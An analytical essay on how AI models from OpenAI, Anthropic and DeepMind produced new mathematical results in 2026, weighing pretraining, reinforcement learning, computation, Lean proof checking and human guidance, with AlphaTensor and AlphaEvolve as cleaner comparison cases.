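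Other proofs contain ideas that are harder to trace to a source. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. *The Month AI Conquered Math* (Alberto, 2026) quotes mathematicians who credited the model with original and ingenious ideas. Within a week, other mathematicians had adapted its technique to disprove another major conjecture, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* (2026). This reuse is better evidence of originality than the praise, because a proof assembled from familiar steps would have given them little to adapt.

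The Riemann proof has both old and new parts. It is based on a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov, who proved a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. Stepanov's argument uses a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude replaced that technique with a long chain of transformations called theta lifts. For a sum over numbers up to $X$, Claude proposed a chain of $\sqrt{X}$ theta lifts, which Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians. That is one person's judgement, and Alpöge admits to not yet being an expert in the parts Claude worked out. Rubinstein has written a guide to the proof that lists the published results it uses, which should make it easier to see how much is new.

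*Quantifying the mathocalypse* found no sign that models mostly produce counterexamples, which would also be a weaker kind of achievement because a lucky search can find one without much theory. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade.

The models haven't yet shown that they can choose the questions. People posed all of these problems, some more than a century ago. *Slopocalypse*, a blog post critical of the October release, argues that solving such problems is only a proxy for new understanding. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) describes an open letter in which 28 Fields Medal winners similarly warned that treating open problems as tests for AI could close off lines of inquiry without producing new techniques or questions. This is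 a serious worry about the results' value to mathematics, but the results are still new.

### What the developers have disclosed

At least five things could have contributed to these results: knowledge from pretraining and other reading, reinforcement learning, computation while answering, proof checkers, and human guidance. The table covers all but reinforcement learning. It includes OpenAI's September proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

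| | Navier–Stokes (September) | 722 manuscripts (October) | Riemann hypothesis (November) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing knowledge | Agents could read a stored copy of the web | Varies; the matrix method uses a theory of Strassen's | Stepanov's argument and many published theorems |
| Computation | About 10,000 agents for 88 hours | About three hours of ChatGPT Pro per result | Months of work with Claude |
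| Proof checker | Lean, after the agents had finished | Lean for 127 of the 372 problems at release | Lean for the whole proof |
| Human guidance | Staff chose the problem and tried easier ones first | Usually one prompt | Alpöge steered the approach |

The rows vary too much for any one of these causes to explain all the results. Navier–Stokes took an enormous amount of computation, with 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*. But in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI says its successes took an average of three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which an ordinary subscriber could use. If the failed attempts took just as long, OpenAI used about 32 hours for each problem solved, which is still modest.

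Human guidance mattered a lot for the Riemann hypothesis, where Alpöge led the work to the right setting before Claude got ahead of him. It mattered much less in October, since most of the problems went through one fixed procedure, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The exceptions included the weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, whose write-up was also edited by people.

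Lean seems to have mattered more for confirming proofs than for finding them, at least after training. OpenAI's agents finished the Navier–Stokes proof before another model, GPT-6 Astra, spent 17 hours translating it into Lean. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* explains that people prepared the manuscripts for the ten August results with the model's help, and the model wrote the Lean versions afterwards. The models must have relied largely on their own checks while they worked. thezvi notes that, according to the published summaries of its reasoning, the October model spent much of its effort on verification. Anthropic reports that copies of Claude reviewed the proof of another result about the Riemann zeta function, looked for counterexamples, proved the result again from scratch and searched 54 papers for a precedent.

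It is also hard to know exactly which human knowledge a model has had access to. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working with Alpöge on related fluid equations for almost a year and had put their drafts into OpenAI's coding tool. Buckmaster says he asked whether the model had trained on those sessions and got no answer (quoted in Willison, 2026, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*). OpenAI said that it hadn't seen the pair's work or looked up any specific user's data. But it couldn't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped to improve its models, according to WSVN's *OpenAI says it has solved one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’*. OpenAI also said that nothing Buckmaster entered in the preceding two months could have influenced the model (Live Science, September 2026).

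### The missing evidence about reinforcement learning

OpenAI's October announcement gives the computation per result but doesn't mention reinforcement learning or any other stage of training. The case that reinforcement learning mattered rests on what laboratories have said about other models. OpenAI reported in 2024 that o1, its first reasoning model, kept improving with more reinforcement learning and with more computation for each answer. In July 2025 OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei credited a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad to progress in the same two areas. DeepSeek-R1 and AlphaProof, whose developers published their methods in detail, also improved greatly during reinforcement learning. The 2026 models were very likely trained with it too.

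*OpenAI's model solves 100+ maths problems, company forms advisory group* (Rai, 2026) reports that OpenAI began training the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof on 28 August. By 1 September, according to a passage that Willison quotes, the company was already impressed by a "step change in performance" and was about to try the model on the hardest open problems. Pretraining a leading model normally takes months, so the training that began on 28 August was probably a later stage applied to an existing model. Reinforcement learning is the most likely candidate, but mid-training or distillation could also produce a rapid improvement, so the timing is only circumstantial evidence for reinforcement learning.

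Older models have reproduced some of the results, which suggests that the newest round of training wasn't always necessary and that some problems had stayed open mainly because nobody had asked a model to solve them. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi reports that two models that were already public, Sol and Fable, also proved that non-sofic groups exist. Mediafax's *OpenAI susține că a rezolvat o problemă matematică* describes a study in which GPT-5.5 Pro reproduced the unit-distance result in eight attempts.

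These repeats were easier than the originals in one respect, because the researchers already knew the answer and knew that a proof existed. Mathematicians had wondered for years whether every group was sofic, and a model that tries to prove the wrong answer will fail. The older models had also been through reinforcement learning, which matters more for the dispute. Comparing one of them with a newer model shows what the latest training added, but not what a base model could have done.

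A proper test would give the base model the same 4,000 problems, the same amount of computation and the same means of checking its answers. If it solved nearly as many, reinforcement learning would have made little difference to discovery. No laboratory appears to have published such a comparison. OpenAI also hasn't released a list of the problems its model failed to solve, which would at least show the limits of the model's abilities.

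### Two cleaner cases

Two earlier DeepMind programs that worked on matrix multiplication make it easier to isolate the causes. Strassen's method multiplies two 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications of numbers instead of eight. Applying it recursively multiplies two 4-by-4 matrices with 49 instead of 64, and nobody improved on that count for decades.

AlphaTensor (2022) turned the search for better methods into a game for one player. A three-dimensional array of numbers, $T$, records which products of entries the answer requires. A method with $R$ multiplications is a way of writing this array as a sum of $R$ simple terms:

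$$T = \sum_{r=1}^{R} u_r \otimes v_r \otimes w_r$$

Each term stands for one multiplication. The numbers in $u_r$ are the weights for summing entries of the first matrix, those in $v_r$ are the weights for the second, and those in $w_r$ determine where the product of the two sums goes in the answer. On each turn, the program picks a term and subtracts it from what is left of the array. It loses a point per turn and finishes when only zeros remain, so a higher score means a method with fewer multiplications.

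AlphaTensor learned to play with a network and a tree search like AlphaZero's. It trained on its own games and on artificial examples, which are easy to make because adding up random terms gives an array with a known solution. Its training included no methods that people had devised. It found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices with 47 multiplications in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. In ordinary arithmetic, it found a way to multiply a 4-by-5 matrix by a 5-by-5 matrix with 76 multiplications, down from the previous best of 80.

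So reinforcement learning can produce new mathematics without human examples to imitate. The credit belongs to learning and search together, as it did with AlphaGo Zero, and people had designed the game.

AlphaEvolve (2025) found new results without any further reinforcement learning. A language model reads a computer program and proposes changes to it. An automatic test then runs each new version and scores it, and the best versions go into later prompts, so the model can build on them. The language model's parameters never change. For matrices of complex numbers, this process produced a method that multiplies two 4-by-4 matrices with 48 multiplications. (The theorem about the 9/4 exponent guarantees only that this size needs at least 12, so 48 may not be the limit.)

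This works because the process keeps each small improvement that the test detects. Suppose that a better method takes ten changes to an existing program, and that the model proposes each change once in 1,000 tries. The chance of getting all ten at once is one in $10^{30}$, so sampling complete answers would never succeed in practice. If the test detects every improvement, the process needs about 1,000 proposals for each one, or 10,000 altogether. Reinforcement learning builds up progress in a similar way when the model practises on easier problems, but that progress is stored in the model's parameters and helps with other problems too.

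AlphaEvolve therefore shows that a checker and a search can take a model past the human record without further training. It doesn't show that a model trained only to imitate human data could do the same, because the Gemini models it used had already been trained partly with reinforcement learning. The method also needs a score that rises with partial progress. Using fewer multiplications is a measurable improvement in a program, but there is no comparable measure of progress for an unfinished proof of the Riemann hypothesis.
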